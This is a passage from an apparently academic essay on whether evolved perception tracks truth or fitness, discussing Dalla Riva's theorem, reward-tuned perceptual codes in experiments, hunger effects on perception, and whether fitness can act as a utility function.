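Two states are *separated* if the animal has some chance of facing a task in which they have different payoffs. Dalla Riva proves that merging separated states into one percept always causes some loss, and that merging any others causes none. All three of the frog's salinities are separated, so it needs three percepts to avoid all errors. If there were also pools of brine, worth nothing for eggs or food, brine could share a percept with high salinity without any loss. Dalla Riva calls percepts "ecologically veridical" when they keep every distinction that the animal's tasks require. A new task can add to these distinctions but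 never removes any.

A single payoff function that averages the frog's two tasks fails to distinguish pools that the frog needs to tell apart. The averaged payoffs are ½, ½ and 0, so percepts tuned to them would merge low with medium, which loses the most payoff of any choice in the table. One of those kinds of pool is excellent for eggs and useless for food, while the other is the reverse. Berke and colleagues object more generally that an animal needs to know what something is worth at the moment it acts, and it can't learn this from an average over all its possible purposes.

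But the theorem gives realists only limited support. Suppose the frog can have only two percepts. Merging low with high then lowers its payoff as much as merging medium with high, although only the second preserves the order of the salinities. If laying eggs instead counts three times as much as feeding, merging low with high lowers the payoff by 1/24 and merging medium with high lowers it by 1/8. The frog then does best with the kind of percept that Hoffman predicts, even though it has two very different tasks. In general, when percepts are scarce, the best set preserves the distinctions that matter most in the most important tasks.

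Even when there are enough percepts, the theorem only concerns which states share a percept. The frog could swap its percepts for low and medium salinity, or experience low salinity as a colour, medium as a sound and high as an itch, and estimate payoffs as well as before. Ecological veridicality is therefore a different standard from the one in Berke and colleagues' simulations, where only order mattered. An interface theorist could accept it fairly easily, since a good desktop also has different icons for files the user needs to treat differently.

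Dalla Riva also finds that evolution reaches the best arrangement accessible by mutation, which may not be the best one possible. In simulations with 11 states, 11 percepts and populations of 500, the outcome depended heavily on the kind of tasks. When the tasks separated every pair of states about equally well, about 63% of agents evolved to distinguish all 11. In a less even family of tasks the figure was about 17%, and in four others it was close to zero. In those four, some pairs of states differed so little in payoff that mutations destroyed the distinction faster than selection could restore it. The number of tasks agents faced in each generation hardly mattered, which fits Berke and colleagues' finding that two tasks are enough if they are different enough.

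### When one sense is not enough

Each task so far has depended on a single quantity. But the value of one quantity often depends on another, as in Martínez's counterexamples to Hoffman.

Suppose a frog's eggs survive in salty, cool pools and fresh, warm ones, but die in salty, warm pools and fresh, cool ones. If all four kinds are equally common, half of the salty pools are good for the eggs, and so are half of the fresh ones. Salinity alone doesn't indicate whether a pool is good, so a tongue that evolved to signal goodness would have nothing to signal. But a tongue that signals salinity is very useful if the frog's skin signals temperature and its brain combines the two. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only on an "extremely impoverished" picture.

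Hunger may make this situation common. A steak's value to a tiger depends on both the steak and how full the tiger's stomach is, and light from the steak carries no information about the stomach. The tiger's eyes can register the steak, but registering its payoff also requires signals from the tiger's body.

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works through every case in a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are three tasks: naming the first digit, naming the second, and saying whether the two differ. The third task has the same structure as the problem of salt and temperature. The four states can be grouped into percepts in 15 ways.

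Grouping the states by their first digit preserves one bit of information and allows perfect answers about that digit. Another grouping merges 00 with 10 but keeps 01 and 11 separate. It preserves more information, 1.5 bits on average, but allows correct answers about the first digit only 75% of the time. So an agent can know less and do better, but only when neither grouping subdivides the other. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues made 135 comparisons in which one grouping did subdivide the other, and the finer grouping's best score was higher in 90 and equal in 45. It was never lower, because an agent can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need.

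An agent with only two percepts can score higher across all three tasks by not specializing in one. If it groups states by their first digit, it gets 100% on that task and 50% on each of the others, for an average of 67%. If it only tells one state apart from the other three, it gets 75% on every task, provided it can choose its answers to suit each one. An agent that has to do any two of the tasks perfectly needs a separate percept for every state, because the answers to any two tasks together identify the state.

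The payoff in this model is the share of correct answers, with no stated link to reproduction. A penalty for information can also reverse the advantage of finer percepts, as it did in the 2010 games. Telling one state from the other three raises the score from 50% to 75%, but if the penalty is more than about 31 percentage points per bit, the agent would score higher by seeing nothing and guessing.

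### If percepts changed with the animal's needs

Berke and colleagues and Dalla Riva both assume that an animal's percepts stay the same when its needs change. Psychologists call this assumption cognitive impenetrability. Under this assumption, goals can direct attention and change what an animal does about a percept, but they cannot change the percept itself. A familiar example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths even after the viewer has measured them.

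If the assumption is false, the frog could manage with two percepts. While it was laying eggs, medium-salinity water would look green and all other water red. When it was hungry, low-salinity water would look green and medium-salinity water red. It would make no errors in either task, whereas any fixed pair of percepts gives an error of at least 1/12. Hoffman's argument would then apply to each need separately, and the world would look different, and be misperceived in a different way, depending on the need.

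Berke and colleagues accept this. They present their argument as conditional and describe impenetrability as deeply controversial. They suggest that it might have evolved because a distortion that helps in one situation can be disastrous in another. If a hill looked steeper to someone with a heavy backpack, that person might avoid a tiring climb. During a flood, the same distortion could make the hill seem a safer refuge than it is. The experimental evidence on whether hunger changes what people see is disputed.

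However, a frog whose percepts changed would still carry information about the world. To sort the same pools one way in the morning and another way in the evening, the frog must have something in it that responds differently to low, medium and high salinity, unless its hormones retune the receptors on its tongue.

A frog could also have both pairs of percepts at once, one for eggs and one for food. Hoffman and Singh discuss this option and think evolution has often used it, with separate representations dedicated to different kinds of action. Low salinity would then be "bad for eggs, good for food", medium would be "good for eggs, bad for food", and high would be bad for both. Each combination occurs at only one salinity level, so any part of the brain that receives both percepts can distinguish all three levels, while either percept alone would confuse two of them.

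Hoffman and Singh doubt that an animal could have a separate representation for every action, because it would eventually need too many. They expect it to have a few, each serving a group of actions with similar payoffs. On Dalla Riva's account, such an animal falls between having one representation for all tasks and having a separate one for each. The more its percepts adapt to the task, the fewer tasks each arrangement of percepts has to serve, and the more coarsely it can represent the world.

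### How many tasks, and who decides?

Some animals may have so few needs that the argument does not apply to them. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle might have only one goal for its ball of dung, and they allow that interface theory could be right about beetles. They also point out that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote each dimension to a particular task.

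This suggests the answer could differ between the senses of a single animal. People use sweetness mostly to decide whether to eat something. They use the length of a branch to decide whether they can reach with it, lean on it, throw it or cross a stream on it. If having many different uses makes a percept veridical, length should be a better guide to the world than sweetness. None of the models tests this directly, but it seems more plausible than a single answer for all of human perception.

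Berke and colleagues think that people have an enormous number of tasks. The uses they list for a tree branch include a weapon, kindling, a splint, an oar and a replacement leg for a standing desk. People can want to use a branch in all these ways, but selection could act only on what their ancestors did and how it affected the number of their descendants. The list of uses that mattered to selection is probably much shorter, although fighting, climbing and making fires may already differ enough to require most of the distinctions that the longer list does.

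Dalla Riva's version handles this better because it weights each task by how often it comes up and how much fitness depends on it. Marshmallows then get little or no weight. Which tasks remain depends on where the animal's ancestors lived, on its body, which has to keep certain quantities in balance, and on what it can do, so a frog has no payoff function for throwing apples.

Fitness therefore determines which tasks count, as the selection reading requires. One can still write fitness as a single function if it includes the animal's bodily state and action. A percept that depends only on the world cannot follow such a function, because it stays the same when hunger changes the payoff.

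This is awkward for the content reading, on which percepts represent fitness value. A frog with three fixed percepts has one for medium salinity, and that percept can't simply mean "good", because medium salinity is good for eggs and bad for food. The longer description "good for eggs and bad for food" fits exactly the pools of medium salinity, and each new task makes it longer without changing which pools it fits. Once an animal uses a percept for a dozen tasks, a list of payoffs looks like a roundabout way of naming a feature of the world.

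None of this shows that any animal sees the world as it is in itself. Ecological veridicality is always relative to a set of tasks. A bat and a monkey in the same tree have different tasks, and each can be blind to differences that matter to the other. Dalla Riva grants that Hoffman is right about differences that no task requires an animal to detect, such as the one between high salinity and brine, because selection puts no pressure on percepts to preserve them. The models also take a set of world states as given and are used to work out which of them an animal should tell apart. They therefore can't settle interface theory's more radical claim, that space and objects belong only to the perceptual interface and not to the world.

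The argument may also seem circular, because it assumes tasks in which differences in the world matter and then concludes that animals will perceive those differences. Dalla Riva replies that the theorem is conditional and that which tasks animals face is a question of fact, just as the positions of masses are in Newtonian mechanics. That is logically fair, but astronomers can measure masses, whereas Berke and colleagues and Dalla Riva drew their payoff functions from mathematical families that were convenient to work with. To predict what a real frog can distinguish, someone would have to find out what it uses its pools for and how much each use contributes to its reproduction.

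That list would not stay fixed either, because animals partly create their own tasks, as Dalla Riva acknowledges. Frogs that could tell fresh pools from brackish ones might start to feed in the fresh ones, and their descendants would then have a need their ancestors lacked.

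## What experiments show about the goals human perception serves

Dalla Riva, like Berke and colleagues, started from payoff functions and worked out which percepts would suit them. Researchers studying people can also work backwards, inferring a goal from the mistakes someone makes. This is possible because no sense is precise enough to prevent every mistake, and the best use of limited precision depends on which mistakes matter.

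### What mistakes reveal

Suppose someone repeatedly has to pick the larger of two fruits. Small fruits are eight times as common as large ones, so pairs of small fruits are 64 times as common as pairs of large ones. Mixed pairs are easy to judge. The person has 9 units of precision to divide between small and large sizes, and doubling the precision in either range halves the smallest difference they can notice there.

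If all mistakes are equally bad, doubling the precision in a range halves the total loss, because half as many pairs are too close in size to tell apart. If the person gets to eat the chosen fruit, doubling the precision cuts the loss to a quarter. The person makes half as many mistakes, and loses half as much fruit with each one because the two fruits are closer in size.

| Goal | Precision for small sizes | Precision for large sizes | Mistakes (relative) | Fruit lost (relative) |
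|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes | 8 | 1 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Most fruit | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9.4 | 1.5 |

The person who wants fruit makes slightly more mistakes but loses about a quarter less, because large fruits get more of the precision. In general, precision should be proportional to a size's frequency if the goal is to avoid mistakes, and to the two-thirds power of that frequency if the goal is reward. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, derived both rules and found that the first also maximises the information the senses carry. Someone who instead had to estimate the sizes of single fruits with the smallest average squared error would do best with 6 units for small sizes and 3 for large.

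Movements allow a similar inference. Muscles are noisy (Körding and Wolpert, 2006), so a hand usually misses its target slightly. Wolpert and Landy, in *Motor control is decision-making*, explain that the best choice depends on prior beliefs, the evidence and the loss function. If an experimenter controls the beliefs and the evidence, people's choices reveal the loss function. In a hypothetical game, 80% of shots land where the player aims and 20% land 5 cm to the right. A player who wants to minimise the average miss should aim straight at the target, while one who wants to minimise the average squared miss should aim 1 cm to the left.

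In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert skewed people's errors and watched how they adjusted their aim. The penalty people attached to an error grew approximately with its square when the error was small, but more slowly when it was large, so occasional big misses influenced their aim less than squared error would predict. This is a measured utility function, but it ranks distances from a target rather than reproductive outcomes.

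*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* calls this kind of loss function error-based because it penalises errors according to their size. A reinforcement-based loss function instead relates each possible movement to its chance of reward. The experiment that bears most directly on Hoffman's argument used pay to change which errors mattered.

### Paying people to see diagonals

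Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, showed people two striped patches for 0.6 seconds and asked which had stripes closer to a 45-degree diagonal. There were two pay rules:

- **Accuracy:** a correct choice earned 15 Swiss francs, and a wrong one earned nothing.
- **Reward:** the chosen patch earned between 1 franc, if its stripes were horizontal or vertical, and 46 francs, if they were exactly diagonal.

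The patches followed the same distribution under both rules. As in natural scenes, stripes near horizontal or vertical were the most common, about 3.4 times as common as exact diagonals by the paper's formula. The best precision for avoiding mistakes would therefore be 3.4 times as high near horizontal and vertical as at the diagonal, while the best precision for earning money would be only about 2.2 times as high.

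As the theory predicts, under the reward rule people's accuracy improved more for patches near the diagonal than for the others, which did not happen under the accuracy rule. They remained more accurate near horizontal and vertical under both rules, which the theory also predicts. Schaffner and colleagues used a number, *q*, to measure how closely precision follows frequency. It should be 2 for someone avoiding mistakes and 4/3 for someone earning money. By the end of training, *q* was 0.38 lower under the reward rule, a little over half of the predicted gap. Overall sensitivity had not changed, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

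Better choices could still come from better use of the same percepts. To check whether the percepts themselves had changed, the researchers had people rotate a patch until it matched one they had just seen, before and after training. People didn't know there would be a second round. Compared with training under the accuracy rule, training under the reward rule made their matches more consistent for diagonals and less consistent near horizontal and vertical.

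In a second experiment, 61 people trained with patches in only two of four places on the screen. After training under the reward rule, the change in their matches appeared only in those two places. This suggests a change early in visual processing, because early visual areas keep a map of the visual field, whereas a general strategy for choosing patches should work anywhere.

The evidence from the matching task is not very strong, though. For both of these results, the statistical model gives a probability of about 4% that the effect goes the other way, which would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The difference in *q* is much clearer, but it comes from the choices.

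In the human experiments, the "fitness" in the paper's title was money, paid under a rule that the experimenters invented. Picking the more diagonal of two striped patches didn't help people's ancestors have more children, and Schaffner and colleagues note that orientation doesn't normally signify reward for people. The experiments therefore show that people's perception can adjust to a current goal, but not that the goal is reproductive success or that evolution tuned anyone's vision to it.

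### Could the rest of the brain compensate?

A realist could reply, as with the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, that rewards need never affect perception because a good decision process can account for them later. Schaffner and colleagues tested this idea with artificial neural networks that did the same task as the human participants. Each network had an encoder, which could pass on only limited information about the patches, and a decision stage that used that information.

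The researchers first trained a network to avoid mistakes, then froze its encoder and retrained the decision stage to maximise reward. This network earned less reward than one trained for reward from the start. Enlarging the decision stage didn't help, because that stage can't recover distinctions the encoder has discarded. When they let the encoder change too, the difference disappeared.

This answers the realist's reply, because a system with limited capacity can be as accurate as possible in more than one way, and the best way depends on the goal. But it supports Hoffman's view less than it may seem to. A network that represents diagonals more precisely still represents orientation, and it need not treat steep and shallow lines as the same just because they earn the same reward.

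A code can suit a payoff function very well without representing the payoff, as Schaffner and colleagues' simulation shows. The simulated agent estimated a quantity for which the middle of the range is best, such as the salt in food, and then compared the estimate with the ideal amount. Its best code was *less* precise just around the ideal, even though the reward was highest there. Amounts of 0.48 and 0.52 are almost equally good when 0.5 is ideal, so confusing them barely reduces the reward.

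The researchers reanalysed brain scans from an earlier study by Castegnetti and colleagues. Volunteers in that study imagined they had crashed on a desert island and could escape by lighting a signal fire or by keeping a boat anchored until morning. In the scanner, they looked at objects from the wreck and imagined using each one for one of these goals. A wooden chair, for example, is good for burning but useless as an anchor, while a heavy safe is the reverse.

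The analysis looked for parts of the brain in which objects of similar usefulness produced similar patterns of activity. Castegnetti and colleagues had found such patterns in prefrontal areas. The supplement to *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* also reports them in the visual areas V2 and V3 and in an area that helps people recognise objects. The same regions still carried information about what the object was, so they did not encode usefulness alone.

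It is hard to tell whether this is perception. The volunteers were imagining fires and anchors, and visual cortex is also active when people imagine things. Firestone and Scholl argue more generally in *Cognition does not affect perception* that brain activity in visual areas doesn't show which mental process has changed, because those areas also take part in imagery, recall and reward.

### The blowfly's eye

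Only one part of Schaffner and colleagues' work concerns a code that evolution may have set. It uses old measurements of six contrast-sensitive cells in the blowfly's visual system and of the contrasts in the fly's woodland habitat. If these cells served to minimise mistakes, the slope of their response at each contrast should be proportional to how common that contrast is. The cells use more of their range for rare contrasts than this rule would predict. The rule for maximising reward fits them almost perfectly, with no adjustable parameters.

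The match is striking, but it depends on the assumption that the fly's reward rises in proportion to contrast, perhaps because of the flowers and fruit it feeds on. Schaffner and colleagues admit that they don't know how contrast affects a blowfly's fitness, and they call the result anecdotal. They also mention that the same curve would be best for a system that ignores reward and only estimates contrast, with a penalty equal to the square root of its error. The cells' responses can therefore rule out some goals, but they are consistent with more than one.

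### Counting dots

Polania, who worked on the diagonal experiments, had earlier run a similar test with numbers and got a different result. In the first experiment by Heng and colleagues, seven people saw two clouds of dots for a fifth of a second and chose the one with more dots. On two days they earned 15 francs for a correct choice, and on the other two they earned a franc for every dot in the cloud they chose. Clouds had between 5 and 55 dots, and clouds with fewer dots were more common. Each person made about 2,400 choices.

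A third code, called decision by sampling, fitted best, ahead of the codes for avoiding mistakes and maximising reward. In this model, each of many units in the brain compares the current cloud with one remembered cloud and signals whether the current one has more dots. The percept is the number of units that signal "more". With 25 units, a cloud with more dots than 60% of earlier clouds would trigger about 15 of them.

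This model was best for six of the seven people when they earned money for accuracy and for all seven when they earned money per dot. It was also best for all six participants in a second experiment, under both pay rules. People adapted to how common each number was, which a third experiment with a different distribution confirmed, but they didn't change their code when the pay rule changed.

Heng and colleagues suggest that sampling from memory needs little knowledge of the environment and still performs nearly as well as the best possible code. If so, people had little to gain from changing. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Heng and colleagues asked which of three fixed codes fitted best, and a partial shift like the one in the diagonal experiments might not have changed which one that was. Still, their result counts against the idea that human perception always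 adjusts to whatever is rewarded.

### Does hunger change what people see?

Food is a better test than francs because it mattered to fitness long before the experiments. Experiments with food also test the previous section's assumption that an animal's percepts stay the same when its needs change.

A much-cited experiment by Radel and Clément-Guillotin seems to show that hunger affects perception. They tested some students after lunch and others while still hungry. According to the Association for Psychological Science (2012), 80 words flashed on a screen for about 1/300 of a second each, and a quarter of them were related to food. After each word, the students rated its brightness and chose which of two words they had seen, such as the French *gateau* (cake) or *bateau* (boat). Hungry students rated the food words as brighter and identified them more accurately.

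Firestone and Scholl reply that recognising a word requires memory as well as vision. Hungry people are probably already thinking about food, which makes food words easier to retrieve from memory after a glimpse. Firestone and Scholl tested this kind of explanation on a similar claim, that moral words are easier to see than others. The moral words in the study behind that claim were related to each other, so seeing one could prepare people for the next. When they used words about clothes instead, such as "robe" and "slippers", they found the same advantage, which suggests that it came from the words being related rather than from vision being tuned to morality.

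Memory doesn't explain the brightness ratings so easily. But a rating can change because a person's judgement changes, and Firestone and Scholl describe a way to distinguish this from a change in perception. An eye defect that made the world look stretched can't explain why El Greco painted elongated figures, as art historians once suggested, because his canvas would have looked equally stretched and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Similarly, if hunger brightens food words, hungry people who adjust one copy of "gateau" to match another should show no effect, because both copies would look brighter. If they still make the adjustable copy too bright, something other than perception is responsible.

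Task demands are another problem. Earlier studies found that people wearing heavy backpacks judge hills to be steeper. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants heard a convincing cover story for the backpack. Among participants who heard no cover story, only those who guessed the hypothesis showed the effect. Hunger experiments can have the same weakness if participants connect being kept from lunch with being asked about cake.

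Firestone and Scholl also discuss a study in which people who had eaten salty pretzels were more likely to see ambiguous surfaces as transparent, as water is. They suggest that the people who weren't thirsty may have concentrated better, since paying attention to a transparent surface can make it look darker, but they haven't tested this explanation. Their general claim, that there is no good evidence for such effects on vision, is weaker than their paper's title.

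Brain recordings show that hunger changes how the brain responds to pictures of food. LaBar, Gitelman and colleagues, in *Hunger selectively modulates corticolimbic activation to food stimuli in humans*, found that these pictures produced stronger responses in the amygdala and two neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe when people were hungry. Stockburger, Weike and colleagues (2008), in *Deprivation selectively modulates brain potentials to food pictures*, tested 16 men after 24 hours without food and again after normal meals, and found that their brain responses to food pictures differed.

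Visual cortex starts to respond to a picture within about a tenth of a second, but in *The Impact of hunger on Food Cue Processing*, the effects of hunger began after about three tenths, and the clearest ones came later. Responses to pictures of flowers weakened at the same time. This looks like attention moving from flowers to food, and the paper also interprets its results in terms of attention. Firestone and Scholl would compare this shift to turning one's eyes towards the food, which changes what one sees without changing how vision works.

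Animal studies allow more direct measurements. Burgess and colleagues (2016) recorded from individual neurons in mice that had learned which images signalled food. Hunger strengthened the responses to those images in a higher visual area but not in primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. In fruit flies, however, hunger affects the sensory neurons themselves. Inagaki and colleagues (2012) found that it releases dopamine onto the neurons that detect sugar, which makes them respond more strongly. Hormones similarly retune the receptors on the tongue of the frog described in the previous section.

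So the assumption that percepts don't change with needs seems roughly right for early vision but wrong for taste, at least in flies. This fits the earlier suggestion that a sense with few uses, such as taste, can follow payoffs more closely than one with many.

The diagonal experiments hold up fairly well against Firestone and Scholl's objections. People's success depended on what they saw, not on how they described it, and it is hard to see how trying to please the experimenter could produce the effect in only two places on the screen. Attention could still explain the effect. Schaffner and colleagues accept this, and suggest that attention may be how the brain adjusts its code so quickly.

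### Tuning by evolution or by learning

Each choice took roughly eight seconds, so people in the diagonal experiments had less than an hour of paid practice. If that is enough to shift precision towards diagonals, selection needn't have built in precision for any particular thing. It may have produced a visual system that can shift precision towards whatever currently brings reward. The selection reading would still be true, but the details of what people see well would depend on what had brought them reward in their own lives.

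Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that an animal's representations reflect ecological constraints, which act over both evolution and individual development. Some of the differences they cite between people are innate, such as colour blindness, while others come from experience, such as brain regions specialised for reading or for Pokémon. Evolution did not select people for recognising Pokémon, so a specialised region alone is not evidence that the specialisation evolved.

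Evolved tuning, unlike learned tuning, should appear in animals that have never experienced the relevant rewards and should persist, at least for a while, when the rewards change. For example, one could raise blowflies where high contrast predicts poor food. If their cells still had the same response curve, learning would be an unlikely explanation. If the curve reversed its emphasis within the flies' lifetimes, the match that Schaffner and colleagues found would be weak evidence of selection on the curve itself.

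One could also raise two related species in identical surroundings. If their percepts differed in ways that matched their ancestors' different payoffs, that would point to evolution, provided their bodies and behaviour hadn't given them different experiences. Such experiments are mostly impossible with people, but comparing newborns with adults, or groups living in very different environments, can provide weaker evidence of the same kind.

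These tests would show where the tuning came from. To show that it follows fitness, someone would also have to measure how much each confusion reduces the number of offspring an animal has, which is much harder than counting francs.

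## Whether fitness can be a utility function at all

Suppose someone measured how many offspring an animal loses through each perceptual mistake. They could then check whether its percepts avoid the mistakes that reduce its offspring most, but that would not show whether the numbers were anyone's utilities. A utility function belongs to a chooser and ranks the outcomes open to it, whereas fitness is a quantity that biologists estimate for organisms and traits, and an organism can have high fitness without choosing anything.

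Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, gives the example of salmon, which put everything into one attempt at breeding and then die. Swimming up a small, clear stream is so dangerous for a large fish that it has little reason to save energy for a second attempt. This looks like a sound decision, but no salmon ever made it. Fish that held some energy back left fewer descendants, and over many generations their way of breeding disappeared. Sterelny suspects that salmon would go on breeding only once even if the streams became safe.

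### The animal as a chooser

Paternotte (2020) separates the claim that natural selection itself maximises something from the claim that it produces individuals who act as if they maximised something. Grafen defends the second claim in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*. A biologist who uses Grafen's analogy works out which of an animal's possible actions would give it the most fitness, and predicts that the animal will take that action even if it knows nothing about fitness.

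Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that when biologists say a trait has an optimum, they must mean it is best for some agent with some goal. In Gardner's view, evolutionary theory identifies the agent as the individual organism and the goal as maximising its inclusive fitness. Biologists can use this idea without believing that any real trait is at its optimum, just as scientists use point masses that don't exist. This is a good defence of the analogy, but it makes fitness a goal that biologists attribute to animals to make predictions.

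*A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen, 2002) is an attempt to give the analogy a firmer basis by connecting it to the equations for changes in gene frequency. Roughly, if every organism already has the best available trait, selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no available alternative would spread. The reverse also holds. The proof assumes that there are no mutations, all individuals face the same problem, and a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is.

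Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it shows when a population will stop evolving. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause anaemia. If everyone in a malarial region had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best available trait. But on average a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none. So a population in which everyone maximises fitness may not stay that way into the next generation, even if its environment does not change.

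According to Birch's review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks it often makes sense to treat organisms and genes as agents. He rejects this for natural selection itself, because it doesn't reliably maximise any quantity. He also rejects it for most groups of animals, because an agent's traits have to serve a single purpose and members of a group usually compete with one another.

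### Hawks and doves

Even when an organism's traits serve one purpose, its fitness can depend on what others do. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals meet in pairs and compete for a prize. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is injured. If the prize adds 2 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 4, two hawks average (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Average when half are hawks |
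|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Hawks spread when they are rare, because a lone hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves get 1. Doves also spread when they are rare, because a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −1. The two types do equally well when half the animals are hawks, and the population settles at that mix. Everyone then averages 0.5, although everyone would get 1 in a population of doves. If *p* is the share of hawks, the mean payoff is 1 − 2*p*², so it keeps falling as hawks spread.

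The biologist R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" doesn't rule this out, because it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. It equates the rate of that part with a kind of genetic variation in fitness, which can't be negative. Suppose hawks increase from 10% to 20% of the population. At 10%, hawks have an average payoff of 1.7 and doves 0.9, for a mean of 0.98. If each type kept the same payoff, the extra hawks would raise the mean to 1.06, which is the kind of increase the theorem describes. But hawks now meet each other more often, and the mean falls to 0.92. Some theorists attribute only the increase at fixed payoffs to natural selection. Birch objects that selection also changes the payoffs when it changes how common the types are, which seems right.

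So selection doesn't maximise the average fitness of a population. Each animal still maximises its own fitness given what the others do, because when half the animals are hawks, none of them could do better by switching. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, calls this a "best response" to the rest of the population and counts it as adaptation. People who each maximise their own utility can also end up with less than they could all have had, so the game is no objection to treating fitness as each animal's utility function. But fitness gives no fixed ranking of traits, because being a hawk is better than being a dove when hawks are rare and worse when they are common.

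The same could happen with percepts. If every animal at the waterhole had the gauge that picks out levels 2 and 3, those levels might become so crowded that an animal with a different gauge would have higher fitness.

Sometimes a population never reaches a state in which everyone has a best response. Okasha describes Californian lizards whose males come in three colours. Aggressive orange males take territory from blue ones but lose matings to yellow ones, which look like females and sneak in. Blue males do better than yellow ones. The frequencies of the three colours keep cycling, and at any time most males are not using the best available strategy. Selection operates throughout, but the lizards don't come to behave like maximisers.

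### When the higher average loses

The steady and fluctuating lineages compared earlier had the same yearly average, but a fluctuating type can lose even when its average is higher. Suppose a steady type leaves 2 offspring every year, while a risky type leaves 1 in bad years and 3.2 in good ones. Good and bad years are equally likely. The risky type averages 2.1, but its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, √(1 × 3.2) ≈ 1.79. After five good years and five bad ones, the steady type has multiplied by 1,024 and the risky type by about 336.

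This happens because bad years hit every member of the risky type at once. If each member's luck were independent, good and bad results would average out, and a large population would grow by a factor of about 2.1 every year. After ten years it would have multiplied by about 1,668 and overtaken the steady type. In both cases, each individual of the risky type has an even chance of 1 or 3.2 offspring, so no utility function that depends only on an individual's own number of offspring can favour the steady option in one case and the risky option in the other.

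Birch's review of Okasha's book describes an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Members of one type leave either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal odds, and all get the same result in a given year. Members of a second type leave either 1 or 8, also with equal odds, but each gets its own result. An individual that wants more offspring should take the first gamble, which is never worse and sometimes better. But selection favours the second, because the second type multiplies by about 4.5 a year, while the first multiplies by 3 in the long run (the geometric mean of 1 and 9). Okasha also constructs a model in which selection produces preferences that no standard utility function over the animals' gambles can represent.

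Robson and Larry Samuelson speculate that this could explain some human fears. People worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving or diet, perhaps because the risks they can't control are the ones that used to hit everyone together.

Grafen responds by counting an organism's offspring as a share of the population's total. One offspring in a population of ten counts for more than a thousand in a population of a million, because it is 10% of the total rather than 0.1%. By this measure, neither the steady type nor the risky type is the best possible. A type that put one sixth of its reproduction into the risky method would leave 1.83 offspring in bad years and 2.2 in good ones, a geometric mean of about 2.008, which is slightly higher than the steady type's.

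| Offspring relative to a member of the mixed type | Bad year | Good year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady method | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Risky method | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1 |

Once the mixed type has taken over, neither method offers a larger expected share, so no individual could gain by changing. In this sense, individuals do maximise their expected share. But the result depends on Grafen's stated assumption that mutations can produce any mixture of the available methods. If only the two pure types existed, a rare risky individual in a steady population would leave on average (0.5 + 1.6)/2 = 1.05 times as many offspring as its neighbours. It would do better by this measure, even though its type would eventually die out.

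The claim that selection maximises expected fitness is therefore false if fitness means the average number of offspring per year. It can be true of the expected share, but then the value of having three offspring depends on how many everyone else has.

### Whose fitness, and in which surroundings?

Anyone who uses fitness as a utility function also has to decide whose fitness to count. Suppose a young animal can eat some food, which would add 2 to its expected number of offspring. Or it can leave the food to its half-sister by the same mother, who would then have 5 more offspring.

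| Whose fitness counts | Value of eating | Value of leaving the food | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family, with all offspring equal | 2 | 5 | Leave it |
| The young animal | 2 | ¼ × 5 = 1.25 | Eat it |
| A gene from its mother | 2 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | Leave it |
| A gene from its father | 2 | 0 | Eat it |

The half-sister has an even chance of carrying the mother's copy of the gene and no chance of carrying the father's. Biologists take such conflicts within an organism seriously. Gardner uses them to argue that the relevant agent is sometimes a particular piece of DNA, and organisms with these conflicts don't meet Okasha's requirement of a single purpose. Birch suggests that Robson's gambles also involve a conflict between an organism and its genes. An organism does best with the gamble that yields 1 or 9 offspring, while a gene spreads faster if its many carriers don't all have a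 bad year together.

When all members of a group are genetically identical, the choice of unit doesn't change the predictions. Gardner points out that we can treat a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's defence, and the predictions are the same. *Capturing the superorganism*, by Gardner and Grafen, extends this way of thinking to groups. But human families aren't clones, so in people the choice of unit does affect the predictions.

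Fitness also depends on the surroundings in which it is measured. Fitness in past surroundings helps explain why a well-fed person still likes ice cream, while fitness in present surroundings helps predict whether that liking will persist over generations. There is no more reason to call one the person's "true" utility function than the other.

Even past surroundings produce individuals that maximise fitness only if those surroundings last long enough. The biologist Peter Hammerstein, whose account Birch discusses, compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop where individuals maximise fitness. The population reaches that stop only if the right mutations occur while the surroundings stay much the same. Sterelny describes how far human social life has changed in the last 10,000 years, so it would be surprising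 if people were at the final stop in every respect.

### When changing the scale changes the question

Schulz finds a difference that would remain even if these choices were settled. Prairie dogs that suffer from extreme temperatures could evolve to tolerate them, or they could dig tunnels where temperatures vary less, which biologists call niche construction. Digging changes which traits are fittest, but a biologist can still compare the results, because fitness is still about offspring after the digging, as it was before.

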